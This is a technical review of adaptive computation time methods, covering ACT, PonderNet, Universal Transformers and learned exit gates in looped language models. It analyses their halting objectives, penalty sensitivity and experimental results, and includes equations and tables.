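The networks set the first halting value just below the threshold, say at 0.98, and kept the following ones at zero until a much later update, say the tenth, where they set it high enough to stop. The first update then has a weight of 0.98 and the tenth a weight of 0.02, so the expected number of steps is 0.98 + 0.2 = 1.18, and the network is penalized for only that many although it performs ten updates. To still benefit from the later updates despite their small weight, the networks made their late outputs enormous. If the answer needs log-odds of 3 and the first output is 0, a tenth output of 150 supplies them, since 0.02 × 150 = 3.

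The same trick barely reduces ACT's own ponder cost. Every update adds one to $N$ regardless of its weight, so the ten updates have a ponder cost of 10.02. Shifting weight to early updates can reduce only $R$, which never exceeds 1.

The trick depends on averaging, since a late output can dominate an average even with a tiny weight. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) describes the same failure in deep image networks and removes its cause by treating the number of steps as a random variable and taking the answer from a single step. Training maximizes the expected log-probability of the right answer minus $\tau$ times the expected number of steps, using a smooth approximation to the random choice. The trained network stops as soon as one halting probability exceeds 0.5. It matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy and needed less memory.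 ACT networks did worse with that stopping rule, as one would expect, since they were trained to answer with an average.

### Four synthetic tasks

Graves trained 20 networks from different random starting points at each penalty. Three of his four synthetic tasks put a sequence of operations into a single input, so a network needs several updates to process it.

The parity task presents 64 numbers at once. Between 1 and 64 of them are 1 or −1, the rest are 0, and the network has to say whether the number of ones is odd. Networks limited to one update had a mean error of almost 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT, the mean error was below 5 percent for every penalty of 0.03 or less. In the more successful networks, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries, and the growth was generally steeper at lower penalties. Graves suspected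 that a higher penalty leads a network to work out the parity of larger chunks at each update. If so, the penalty changes how the network computes as well as when it stops, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting a shift in stopping times after retraining.

In the logic task, each input holds two bits and up to ten logic gates. The network applies the gates one after another and must carry the result over to the next input. The error was about 20 percent without ACT and practically zero with ACT at penalties of 0.01 or less. The number of updates rose gradually between five and ten gates, as expected, but some networks took more than ten updates to evaluate a single gate, even though its truth table has only four rows.

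Neither stopping rule would produce this if the answer were available early. Both would wait if the network's method gave no usable answer until the tenth update, but Graves does not report the provisional outputs that would show whether this was the case. Even then, such a method is a poor solution under an objective that penalizes every update. Graves thought the networks might use one procedure for up to about five gates and another for more. The networks could also have kept using a wasteful procedure because the gradient does not reflect the benefit of cutting many updates at once, though nobody seems to have tested this.

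In the addition task, the network reads up to five numbers of up to five digits each and reports the running total. ACT networks solved the task perfectly at every penalty. Those trained at the highest penalties used the fewest updates, adding about one per additional digit, as expected of efficient long addition.

In the sorting task, the network receives 2 to 15 random numbers one at a time and must output their order. The error fell from around 12 percent to around 6 percent at the best penalty, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Most of the extra updates came near the end of the input, when the network could compare all the numbers. Under the training objective, the lower error justifies the extra computation only if the penalty $\tau$ is low enough.

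### Punctuation and ID numbers

Graves also trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia's raw text, including its markup. ACT barely changed their accuracy, and they used few extra updates. The locations of those updates are more informative, because the text contains cases where the two stopping rules give different results.

One passage includes two ID numbers. Nothing in the preceding text determines their digits, so the loss stays high however long the network computes. If all ten digits are equally likely, even the best possible predictor has an average loss of 2.3. An aspiration-level rule that required a lower loss would run to the cap on every digit. The network did not increase its computation on the ID numbers. Graves found this unsurprising, since more computation would not have improved the predictions. He hoped that computation time might therefore separate structure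 from noise better than the loss does.

The network took longer at full stops and commas than at ordinary spaces between words, although the character after a full stop or comma is almost always a space. An aspiration-level rule would stop there immediately, because the prediction is good at once. The second term of the gradient, which measures how the carried state affects later losses, accounts for the difference. Extra updates at a full stop can't do much to improve the prediction of the space, but they may help to predict the next sentence. Graves suggested that the network was preparing its predictions for the next word or clause.

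Both observations fit the marginal-value rule, provided that the gain includes later predictions, and both count against a fixed level for the current prediction. But the evidence is thin, because the ID numbers come from one passage processed by one network, trained at a penalty of 0.006. The halting values also need not reflect a prediction that further computation would be useless. ID numbers appear throughout Wikipedia's markup, so the network could have learned to give digits in that position a high halting value, and full stops a low one. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the network on a kind of noise absent from its training data.

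### Images and transformers

*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016) applied ACT to an image classifier with 101 layers. The layers form four blocks of up to 23 units, and each unit adds a correction to the previous unit's output. In the spatial version, every position in the image has its own running total, so the network can stop processing a patch of sky early while it continues to process a face. This gave better accuracy for the same computation than either a single stopping point for the whole image or a network of fixed depth. The positions that received more computation also matched well with where people look.

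Figurnov and colleagues train the network to minimize the classification loss plus $\tau$ times the ponder cost. They write that it stops at a position once its features are "good enough", which suggests an aspiration level, but the objective doesn't specify how good is good enough.

They also ran into a problem that Graves's networks don't have. When the network tends to stop before reaching the last units in a block, those units get little training signal and stay poor. The gain from using them is then smaller than the penalty, so the network learns never to reach them. Recovery is possible but very slow. Because the gain from another step depends on how well that step has been trained, weighing the gain against the penalty can be correct at each moment of training and still cut off computation that would have become worthwhile. A recurrent network avoids this because all its updates share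 the same weights.

A transformer can share weights in the same way. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that applies a single layer repeatedly and gives each token its own ACT halting unit. When a token stops, the model copies its state forward unchanged so that the tokens still running can keep using it.

They tested the model on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks based on short stories. With joint training on all 20 tasks and 10,000 examples per task, halting reduced the average error from 0.47 to 0.29 percent. The average number of steps per token was 2.3 for questions that depend on one fact from the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. Both stopping rules predict this pattern. In the stories with three relevant facts, many tokens stopped after one or two steps and only a few ran longer, so the model had apparently learned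 to use few steps on irrelevant sentences. In machine translation, however, halting made the results slightly worse.

### Adaptive against fixed repetition

Most of the early results compare a network that may take many updates with one that takes a single update, so the improvement could come from adapting the amount of computation or just from having more of it. In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) separated these two explanations by training networks with no halting unit, which repeat every input a fixed number of times and use the last state. They counted a task as solved at 98 percent accuracy.

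| Task | Network | Solved | Training steps | Average updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | ACT, penalty 0.1 | no | – | 1.00 |
| Parity | ACT, penalty 0.01 | yes | 53,000 | 1.81 |
| Parity | ACT, penalty 0.001 | yes | 55,000 | 2.04 |
| Parity | Fixed at 2 | yes | 22,000 | 2 |
| Addition | ACT, penalty 0.1 | no | – | 1.01 |
| Addition | ACT, penalty 0.01 | yes | 899,000 | 5.08 |
| Addition | ACT, penalty 0.001 | no | – | 11.91 |
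| Addition | Fixed at 2 | no | – | 2 |
| Addition | Fixed at 3 | yes | 997,000 | 3 |
| Addition | Fixed at 5 | yes | 514,000 | 5 |

Two updates for every input were enough for parity, and the network learned the task in less than half the training that ACT needed. On addition, a fixed three updates matched the best ACT network, which averaged five. ACT's only advantage was a slightly lower average number of updates on parity, 1.81 against 2. On these tasks, the improvement that Graves had found seems to come from repeating the update. The designer still has to find the right number of updates, since two are too few for addition, but choosing $\tau$ also takes a search.

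Language tasks give adaptation somewhat more support. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and its designers chose passages where people need the whole text to guess it. Dehghani and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. The Universal Transformer with halting had a perplexity of 142 on the test passages, using 8.2 steps on average. Versions with a fixed six, eight or nine steps had perplexities of 319, 202 and 239, so the extra steps alone don't explain the difference. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 17 or 18 percent to 19. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting acts as a regularizer, helping the model generalize by discouraging needless processing.

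Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, found a smaller advantage for ACT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their network reached 82.7 percent accuracy with ACT, taking five steps on average, and 81.7 percent with four fixed steps. When they fixed the number of steps in the trained model, accuracy was about the same from 4 steps to 20. They attribute the small rise under ACT to the weighted average over steps, which could help even if the network chose its stopping point badly.

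*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026), from this month, repeats the test at a much larger scale, with language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that apply one block of layers up to eight times per token. At 140 million parameters, the ACT model's loss was 1.203 bits per byte of text, clearly better than the 1.219 of a model trained with random numbers of repetitions. A model trained to run all eight repetitions every time reached 1.205, but running the evaluation on different hardware can change a score by more than the gap between that and ACT. Wu and colleagues chose ACT's penalty, 0.0001, from three candidates for quality. They describe a further search as covering penalties at which ACT's depth varies between tokens, so the halting unit was probably doing very little at 0.0001.

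### Sensitivity to the penalty

Nearly everyone who has used the method has had trouble choosing $\tau$. Graves saw no obvious way to pick a good value unless the financial costs of computation and errors were known. In addition experiments by Fojo and colleagues, the network made only one update per input at a penalty of 0.1, too few to solve the task. At 0.001 it made almost twelve and also failed. Graves's networks had solved addition at every penalty he tried, with a lower learning rate and a different training procedure. Neumann and colleagues found that the best penalty changed when they changed the part of the network that reads the sentences.

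The problem is extreme in looped language models. *LT2* (2026) keeps the number of repetitions fixed during pretraining, partly because small changes in the penalty can switch a model from stopping every token after one repetition to running every token to the cap. Optimization trouble may contribute, but the marginal-value rule alone can produce such a switch. If each of eight repetitions lowers the loss by about 0.003, a penalty of 0.002 per repetition makes all eight worthwhile, while a penalty of 0.004 makes none worthwhile after the first. A moderate change in the penalty leads to a moderate change in computation only when the gains shrink steadily from step to step.

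Later designs tried to repair the gradient or replaced the halting scheme. *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning* (2020) proposes a version without the jumps, which reached a given accuracy on questions about images in fewer steps. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes a trend among descendants of the Universal Transformer to drop adaptive halting but keep the shared weights. *PonderNet* (2021) returned to treating halting as a probability distribution, and reports solving the bAbI tasks in 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the Universal Transformer with ACT.

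## PonderNet, halting as a probability distribution with a prior

Adaptive computation time (ACT) averages the outputs of all its steps, and its gradient reflects only a small part of what an early stop would save. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell changed both in *PonderNet*. Their network halts at random with learned probabilities, and training minimizes the average loss over all the steps at which it might halt. The loss also penalizes each step, by an amount that follows from two settings the designer chooses, although they write that they don't explicitly minimize the number of steps.

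### From halting probabilities to a loss

After step $n$, the halting unit outputs $\lambda_n$, the probability of halting there if the network has not halted earlier. The probability of halting at exactly step $n$ is $p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{m<n} (1-\lambda_m)$, as in the version of ACT that Graves abandoned.

In the worked example for ACT, halting values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gave the four updates weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. PonderNet would turn the same values into halting probabilities of 0.1, 0.27, 0.252 and 0.189, leaving a probability of 0.189 of continuing to a fifth step.

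Graves's networks had exploited this scheme by making a rarely used late output enormous. PonderNet prevents this by averaging losses instead of outputs. If the first output gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent, its loss is 0.69. A network that halts at that output 98 percent of the time has an average loss of at least 0.68, however large its tenth output is. Averaging losses also gives a higher loss in ordinary cases. In the ACT example, the averaged output had a loss of 0.24, while the four separate losses, averaged with the same weights, give 0.40.

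At inference, PonderNet halts after each step with probability $\lambda_n$, so the same input can get different numbers of steps on different runs. It returns only the output of the step where it halts. PonderNet saves computation only at inference, because training needs the losses from many steps for every example, whereas ACT does the same calculation in training and at inference. PonderNet also makes one halting decision for the whole input, while ACT makes one for each element of a sequence.

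The full training loss is

$$L = \sum_n p_n L_n + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g), \qquad g_n = \lambda_p (1-\lambda_p)^{n-1}.$$

Here $g$ is the prior, a distribution over steps that the designer fixes in advance. It is a geometric distribution, which comes from halting with the same probability $\lambda_p$ after every step, and its mean is $1/\lambda_p$ steps. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_n p_n \ln(p_n/g_n)$, measures how far the network's halting distribution is from the prior and is zero when they match. Its weight $\beta$ was 0.01 in the experiments. Banino and colleagues wanted the KL term to pull the network towards $1/\lambda_p$ steps and to keep some probability on every step, so that training explores them all.

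### The price inside the prior

*PonderNet* does not expand the KL term, but the algebra is short. Substituting the geometric prior gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g) = -\beta H(p) + \beta \ln\!\frac{1}{1-\lambda_p}\,\sum_n n\,p_n + \text{constant}.$$

$H(p) = -\sum_n p_n \ln p_n$ is the entropy of the halting distribution, which is zero if the network always halts at the same step and grows as the probability spreads out. The loss therefore contains a bonus for spreading out and a charge on the expected number of steps. The charge per step is

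$$c = \beta \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda_p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 0.001 at $\lambda_p = 0.1$, 0.007 at 0.5 and 0.023 at 0.9. Figurnov and colleagues had used the same relation in reverse in their probabilistic version of ACT. To reproduce ACT's penalty $\tau$, they needed a geometric prior with a halting probability of $1-e^{-\tau}$. Their objective has no entropy bonus, because they wanted a single best stopping step for each input.

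The KL term's penalty on steps and its entropy bonus balance when the halting distribution equals the prior, which is why the term seems to pull towards $1/\lambda_p$ steps. But a network that always halts at the same step gets no entropy bonus, so halting earlier always lowers its KL term, even if it already takes far fewer than $1/\lambda_p$ steps.

A cap of $N$ steps can change this. If the designer rescales the prior so that its first $N$ terms add up to 1, the penalty for each extra step stays the same. The designer can instead give all the leftover probability to the last step, which is how *PALBERT* (Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2022) describes PonderNet's prior. Halting at the cap then reduces the penalty by $\beta \ln(1/\lambda_p)$. At $\lambda_p = 0.1$ the reduction is 0.023, while the nineteen steps from the first to the twentieth add only 0.020 in total. With a cap of 20, this loss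 would penalize running to the cap slightly less than stopping after one step.

### The best halting distribution

Suppose the halting unit could produce any distribution it liked, and hold the losses of the individual steps fixed. (They are expected losses, since the network doesn't know the right answer.) Minimizing the training loss then gives

$$p^*_n = \frac{g_n\, e^{-L_n/\beta}}{\sum_m g_m\, e^{-L_m/\beta}}.$$

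Dividing the probability of one step by that of the step before it shows how the comparison works:

$$\frac{p^*_{n+1}}{p^*_n} = \exp\!\left(\frac{L_n - L_{n+1} - c}{\beta}\right).$$

The later step is more likely exactly when it lowers the loss by more than the penalty for the added computation. This is the same comparison as in the marginal-value rule, except that $\beta$ makes it gradual. Adding the same amount to every loss leaves the halting probabilities unchanged, so they depend on how low each step's loss is relative to the others rather than on a fixed standard of quality.

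The table shows the formula's results for the three inputs from the first section, with $\beta = 0.01$, a rescaled prior and a cap at the last step listed.

| Input | Loss after each step | Halting probabilities at $\lambda_p = 0.1$ | Halting probabilities at $\lambda_p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.25, 0.05, 0.04 | 0, 0.29, 0.71 | 0, 0.79, 0.21 |
| Hard | 2.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.09 | 0, 0, 0, 0.29, 0.71 | 0, 0, 0, 0.79, 0.21 |
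| Noise | 5.0 at every step | 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01, 0, 0 |

On both solvable inputs, the final step lowers the loss by 0.01. At $\lambda_p = 0.1$ the penalty for an extra step is only 0.001, so most of the probability goes to the final step. At $\lambda_p = 0.9$ the penalty is 0.023, which outweighs the improvement, so most of the probability goes to the step before. The easy and hard inputs get the same probabilities even though their losses differ. An aspiration level of 0.3 would stop the hard input at step 3, which here gets a probability of less than one in ten million at either $\lambda_p$.

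On noise, the expected loss is the same at every step, so the best halting distribution is the prior itself. With $\lambda_p = 0.1$ and a cap of 20, the network then runs for seven to nine steps on average, depending on how the prior treats the cap. A strict marginal-value rule would stop at step 1, because no computation can help on such an input. The extra steps come from the entropy bonus, so a long run on noise is not good evidence of an aspiration level in a network trained this way, though it normally would be. A better test is whether the network runs to the cap every time, as it would if it halted only on reaching a good answer.

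The best value of $\lambda_n$ is $p^*_n$ divided by the total probability of step $n$ and all later steps, so it depends on how the current answer compares with all later answers, not just the next one. ACT's gradient could keep a network running from update 3 to update 10 even if the gain was worth only two steps' penalties. PonderNet's loss includes the penalty for all seven extra steps, so stopping at update 3 gives a lower loss.

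Theorists of bounded rationality arrived at the same exponential form years earlier. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) gives the probability of choosing an option as proportional to its prior probability times $e^{\alpha U}$, where $U$ is the option's utility. According to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), such equations can be read as "a stochastic satisficing procedure". A person draws options at random from the prior and accepts each with a probability that depends only on its utility. The first option accepted follows exactly this distribution.

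So the formula alone doesn't rule out satisficing. But that procedure has to draw options in any order, often more than once, while a network has to take its steps in sequence. A halting unit that used only the current answer would continue past every step when given noise and reach the step cap, instead of following the prior.

A footnote in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) distinguishes information-theoretic bounded rationality from Russell's metareasoning because the former can't reason about resource costs. The KL term penalizes departures from the prior, whatever the prior is. In PonderNet, it penalizes computation only because the geometric prior makes halting at each step less likely than halting at the one before.

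### What a uniform prior does to the price

If the prior gives each of $N$ steps the same probability, the KL term reduces to $\ln N - H(p)$, which still rewards entropy but no longer penalizes additional steps. The best distribution is then proportional to $e^{-L_n/\beta}$, so a later step is more likely than an earlier one whenever its loss is lower, however slightly.

This matters because some looped language models use a uniform prior. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) argues for this prior because it "imposes no structural depth preference", and notes that the KL term then acts purely as entropy regularization. Such a model may still often stop early. On an input where all the steps are equally good, the best distribution averages $(N+1)/2$ steps because the loss favors higher entropy, not because it penalizes computation. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped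 LMs* (2026) reports that without entropy regularization, the gate puts all its probability on the last loop.

### Parity, story questions and linked images

Banino and colleagues first tested PonderNet on Graves's parity task, with a cap of 20 steps. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. With a prior of 0.1, whose mean is ten steps, the trained networks settled at roughly three.

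*PonderNet* presents this as robustness to the prior. The penalty of 0.001 per step does push in that direction, but it's too weak to explain the result. If the answer had been equally good at every step from the third on, the best distribution would have followed the prior from there and averaged 9 or 10.5 steps, depending on how the cap is treated. Either the later answers were worse, or training stopped short of the best distribution. Both are plausible because the loss multiplies each step's error by that step's halting probability, so once a network usually halts at step 3, it gets little training to answer correctly at step 8.

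The same weighting probably explains why no network solved parity at $\lambda_p = 0.9$, the only prior that failed. This prior gives all the steps from the third on a combined probability of only 1 percent, so a network that starts near it hardly trains the steps it needs. The penalty for further steps can't have made guessing the better choice, because two more steps would add only 0.023 each to the loss and would remove the 0.69 that comes from guessing.

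In a harder test, networks trained on inputs of 96 numbers with at most 48 nonzero entries were tested on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and increased its steps to about five, while ACT stayed at chance. The extra steps show that the halting unit responded sensibly to inputs outside its training range. Both stopping rules would produce these extra steps, so the result doesn't show which rule the unit followed. The experiment also didn't include a network that always runs five steps, which might have done as well.

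ACT did surprisingly badly in these comparisons. It solved ordinary parity at only a few of the penalties tried, between 0.0002 and 0.02, and results varied widely between runs. Graves had reported mean errors below 5 percent throughout that range, so part of PonderNet's lead may come from being compared with a weak version of ACT.

On the bAbI story questions, a transformer with PonderNet halting had an average error of 0.15 percent, compared with 0.29 percent for the Universal Transformer with ACT. Both solved all 20 tasks, and the spread between runs was several times larger than the difference between the models. The paper reports 1,658 steps for PonderNet and 10,161 for the Universal Transformer, but doesn't say what these totals cover. They can't be steps per question, because PonderNet was limited to 10. The Universal Transformer also halts separately for each token, while PonderNet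 halts once for the whole input. The counts may well reflect a real reduction in computation, but they don't show how much less PonderNet does per question or whether it halts at better moments.

The last task was paired associative inference. The network's memory holds pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C, taken from 16 triples. Given A, it has to pick C over an image from another triple, although it has never seen A and C together. PonderNet was right 97.9 percent of the time, close to the 98.3 percent of MEMO, a network designed for this task, and well above the Universal Transformer's 85.6 percent. On questions about pairs stored directly in memory, all three scored at least 97 percent, so PonderNet's advantage over the Universal Transformer is specific to questions that require chaining two facts. Halting may not be the cause, because the PonderNet version also had an added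 memory and learned how many times to apply its decoder, and the Universal Transformer's figures came from an earlier paper.

### Random exits and neglected steps

When Balagansky and Gavrilov added PonderNet to ALBERT, a language model that applies one layer twelve times, the average score on the development sets of eight language tasks fell from 84.0 to 81.2. They attributed the drop to halting at random. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, random halting scored 50.8, while averaging the predictions of all layers, weighted by their halting probabilities, scored 55.9, close to ordinary ALBERT's 57.0. Their own method stops once the halting probabilities add up to more than 0.5, and it scored 55.7 without running every layer.

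Their choice of $\beta$ probably made the randomness worse. They used 0.5, while the original experiments used 0.01. Ignoring the prior, the exponential formula makes an answer whose loss is 0.1 lower than another's only 1.2 times as likely to be the stopping point when $\beta$ is 0.5, compared with about 22,000 times when it is 0.01. Such a high $\beta$ keeps the halting distribution close to the prior, which is spread over all twelve layers.

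A small $\beta$ also causes a problem, as an experiment on binary addition showed. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. They counted an answer as right if it was correct after any of the loops they checked, so the score measures what the network learned to compute, regardless of whether it would have stopped at that loop.

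| Training method | Accuracy on longer numbers | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 loops | 34.2% | 7.4 |
| PonderNet-style halting | 29.4% | 15.1 |
| RL-Halting | 45.0% | 2.7 |

The PonderNet-style networks were sensitive to the order of the training data and often halted at nearly the same loop every time, even with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.01. As one explanation, Kuo and colleagues suggest that some loops get a slightly higher halting probability early in training, which gives their losses more weight. The answers at those loops would then improve faster, leading the halting unit to shift still more probability to them. RL-Halting, their alternative, draws one stopping point per example, trains only the answer at that point and rewards the halting unit when the loss there is low. Their results with PonderNet-style networks are hard to reconcile with PonderNet's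 near-perfect extrapolation on parity, though they tested addition and used a different kind of network.

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested directly whether the weighting does harm. Its networks solved arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations, using at most six loops. Some had a PonderNet-style halting unit. Others had none, and training weighted their loss at each loop by the prior itself, which was the same for every input. After training, Popescu and colleagues stopped these networks once the leading answer's score was far enough ahead of the runner-up's.

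With a geometric prior of 0.3, the networks without a halting unit needed 1.4 loops on average to reach 95 percent accuracy, and 1.5 to reach 98 percent. Networks with a simple halting unit needed 2.8 loops for 95 percent and never reached 98, even with the best $\beta$ for them. Networks with a larger halting unit needed 3.6 loops. On a version of parity with up to 40 bits, the gap was much smaller. Under a uniform prior, both kinds of network reached 99.6 percent, taking 1.3 loops without a halting unit and 1.8 with the simple one.

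The halting units had learned to give harder expressions more loops. To find out why the results were still poor, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted new halting units to them. On a network trained with fixed weights, the new unit stopped early with little loss of accuracy. On a network trained jointly with a halting unit, the new unit did no better than the original. The poor results therefore came mainly from the answers that joint training had produced at each loop, and much less from how well the halting unit chose among them.

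## Learned exit gates in looped language models

The networks that Popescu and colleagues found to suffer from joint training were small and solved arithmetic. The main test of a trained exit gate in a full language model is Ouro, a pair of looped models that Zhu and colleagues released in October 2025 and describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Looping lets a model compute more without storing more weights. In Ouro the repeated block is the whole stack of layers, 24 of them in the model with 1.4 billion weights and 48 in the one with 2.6 billion. A token can go through it up to four times. (Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops, but training became unstable.)

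They report that the two models match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion weights on most benchmarks. They also measured accuracy after each loop, including loops beyond the four used in training. In the table, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition math problems, and the Thinking model is a version of Ouro trained to write out its reasoning.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
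|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU (%) | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 (%) | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

On MMLU, the second loop adds 19 points, the third adds 6, and the fourth adds less than 1. A model that identified which tokens need the later loops could skip much of the computation with little loss of accuracy.

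### Exiting by cumulative probability

After each loop $t$, Ouro's exit gate reads the token's state and gives a halting probability $\lambda_t$ like PonderNet's. The probability $p_t$ of exiting at exactly loop $t$ follows in the same way, except that the fourth loop gets whatever probability is left. At inference there is no random draw. The model adds up the exit probabilities and takes its prediction from the first loop where the total reaches a threshold $q$:

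$$t_{\text{exit}} = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{t=1}^{m} p_t \ge q\Big\}.$$

Suppose the gate's first three values for a token are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The exit probabilities are then 0.1, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.27, with running totals of 0.1, 0.46, 0.73 and 1. The token exits at loop 2 if $q$ is 0.3, at loop 3 if it is 0.5, and at loop 4 if it is 0.9.

The user can change $q$ without retraining. Because $q$ refers only to the gate's own probabilities, it is neither a target for answer quality nor a penalty on computation. The meaning of the exit rule therefore depends on what the gate's probabilities were trained to represent.

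### Stage I, where depth is free

Zhu and colleagues train the gate in two stages. In stage I it learns together with the rest of the model, and the loss for each token is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t L_t \;-\; \beta H(p),$$

where $L_t$ is the loss of the prediction after loop $t$ and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the exit probabilities.

Without the entropy term, the gate ends up sending every token through all the loops. Later loops usually predict a little better, so moving probability towards them lowers the average loss. The last loop's prediction then counts for more in training and improves faster than the others, so moving still more probability there lowers the loss further. The loss doesn't penalise extra loops, so nothing counters this feedback. Kuo and colleagues suspected that a similar feedback in their PonderNet-style networks favoured whichever loop got ahead early.

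The entropy term prevents the collapse by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability across exit steps. Like PonderNet's term with a uniform prior, it doesn't penalize depth.

Suppose a token's losses after the four loops are 3.00, 2.60, 2.50 and 2.48, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value used in most of Ouro's training. The formula for the best halting distribution then gives exit probabilities of about 0, 0.05, 0.38 and 0.57. With $q$ at 0.5, the token runs all four loops, although the fourth lowers its loss by only 0.02. If a token's four predictions are equally good, the formula gives each loop a probability of 0.25, and the token exits at loop 2, one loop later than it needed to.

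### Stage II, where the gate learns from measured gains

In stage II, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token they measure how much the latest loop lowered the loss,

$$I_t = \max(0,\; L_{t-1} - L_t),$$

and turn this gain into a target for the probability of continuing, using the squeezing function $\sigma$ from Graves's halting unit:

$$w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big).$$

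Training pushes the gate's continuation probability $1-\lambda_t$ towards $w_t$. The threshold of 0.005 works like a price per loop, because the target rises above one half only when the gain exceeds it. Some values:

| Gain from the latest loop | Target probability of continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 |

The targets never fall below 0.44, although Zhu and colleagues describe a target near 0 as the signal to exit. The gain can't be negative, so a useless loop gets the lowest target, and a slope of 50 is too gentle to bring that target near 0 over a distance of 0.005. (Lowering it to 0.01 would take a slope of about 900.) If the gate gives no chance of exiting at loop 1 and later loops bring no gain, the cumulative exit probability is 0.56 after loop 2 and 0.81 after loop 3. With $q$ at 0.9, the token therefore runs all four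 loops, although the last three don't help.

The label at loop $t$ also uses the gain from loop $t$, whereas the marginal-value rule needs the gain from the next loop. If the second loop lowers the loss by 0.1 and the third by nothing, the target at loop 2 is 0.99, and the token goes on to a third loop that does not help it. When gains shrink from loop to loop, the last gain always overstates the next one, so tokens tend to run for too many loops.

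Counting every loss increase as a zero gain has a similar effect. Suppose a loop lowers the loss by 0.1 on half the tokens and raises it by 0.1 on the other half, with nothing in the state to tell them apart. The loop leaves the average loss unchanged, but the gate's targets are 0.99 for the first half and 0.44 for the second, so it learns their average, a 71 percent chance of continuing.

All this suggests that gates trained on such labels will exit late, and there is some evidence that they do. Popescu and colleagues fitted new gates to frozen networks, training some on labels of measured gains, modelled on Ouro's stage II, and the others with PonderNet's objective. The gates trained on measured gains tended to exit later and were no more accurate for the number of loops they used. Nobody seems to have tested which property of the labels is responsible.

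In Ouro itself, stage II still helped. At an average of 2.5 loops on MMLU, the gate reached about 64 percent accuracy after stage I alone and 66 percent after stage II. Zhu and colleagues compare this favourably with fixed numbers of loops. A more demanding comparison, based on their figures, is to give two loops to a random half of the questions and three to the rest, which also averages 2.5 loops and would score 63.6 percent. By that measure, the gate had learned almost nothing useful in stage I about which questions to give more loops, but after stage II it beat random allocation by a little over two points.

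### Trajectory and readout

Popescu and colleagues use "trajectory" for the sequence of states a looped network goes through, and "readout" for any rule that picks which loop to answer from. A learned gate affects both, whereas in networks trained with fixed loss weights, the stopping rule is added only after training and so affects only the readout.

In the arithmetic task, Popescu and colleagues left out the length marker that other versions include for each expression, so a network could not read the difficulty from the input. The table gives the average number of loops, out of six, that networks needed to reach each level of accuracy. The margin rule stops once the top answer's score is far enough above the second's.

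| Loss weights in training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring early loops | Same loop for every input | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed, favouring early loops | Margin | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Fixed, equal | Same loop for every input | 4.5 | 6.0 | never |
| Fixed, equal | Margin | 2.2 | 2.7 | never |
| Set by a gate, early prior | Simple gate | 2.8 | never | never |
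| Set by a gate, uniform prior | Simple gate | 4.5 | 4.5 | never |

A rule that stops once the top answer's probability is high enough reached 99 percent at 1.5 loops. With the early prior, the gated networks did worse than even the networks without adaptive stopping, which reached 95 percent with 2.5 loops for every input.

Popescu and colleagues traced this to the poor answers that joint training could produce. They recorded accuracy at every loop, and one network with a gate got only 76 percent right even when it ran all six, whereas a network with fixed weights got everything right. Changing the stopping rule could not have fixed the gated network's answers.

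The uncertainty of the fixed-weight networks' answers was also a good signal for when to stop, although the networks were not trained to provide one. At each loop, this uncertainty ranked expressions almost perfectly by their number of operations, and it stayed high for more loops on expressions longer than any in training. However, putting nearly all the weight on the first loop made the later loops perform worse and lowered the best accuracy a network could reach.

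The margin and probability rules are aspiration levels that the experimenters chose by hand. They work well here partly because every expression has a definite answer, to which the network can assign a high probability. In ordinary text the next word is often unpredictable, and in those cases such a rule would run to the last loop, as an aspiration level does on noise.

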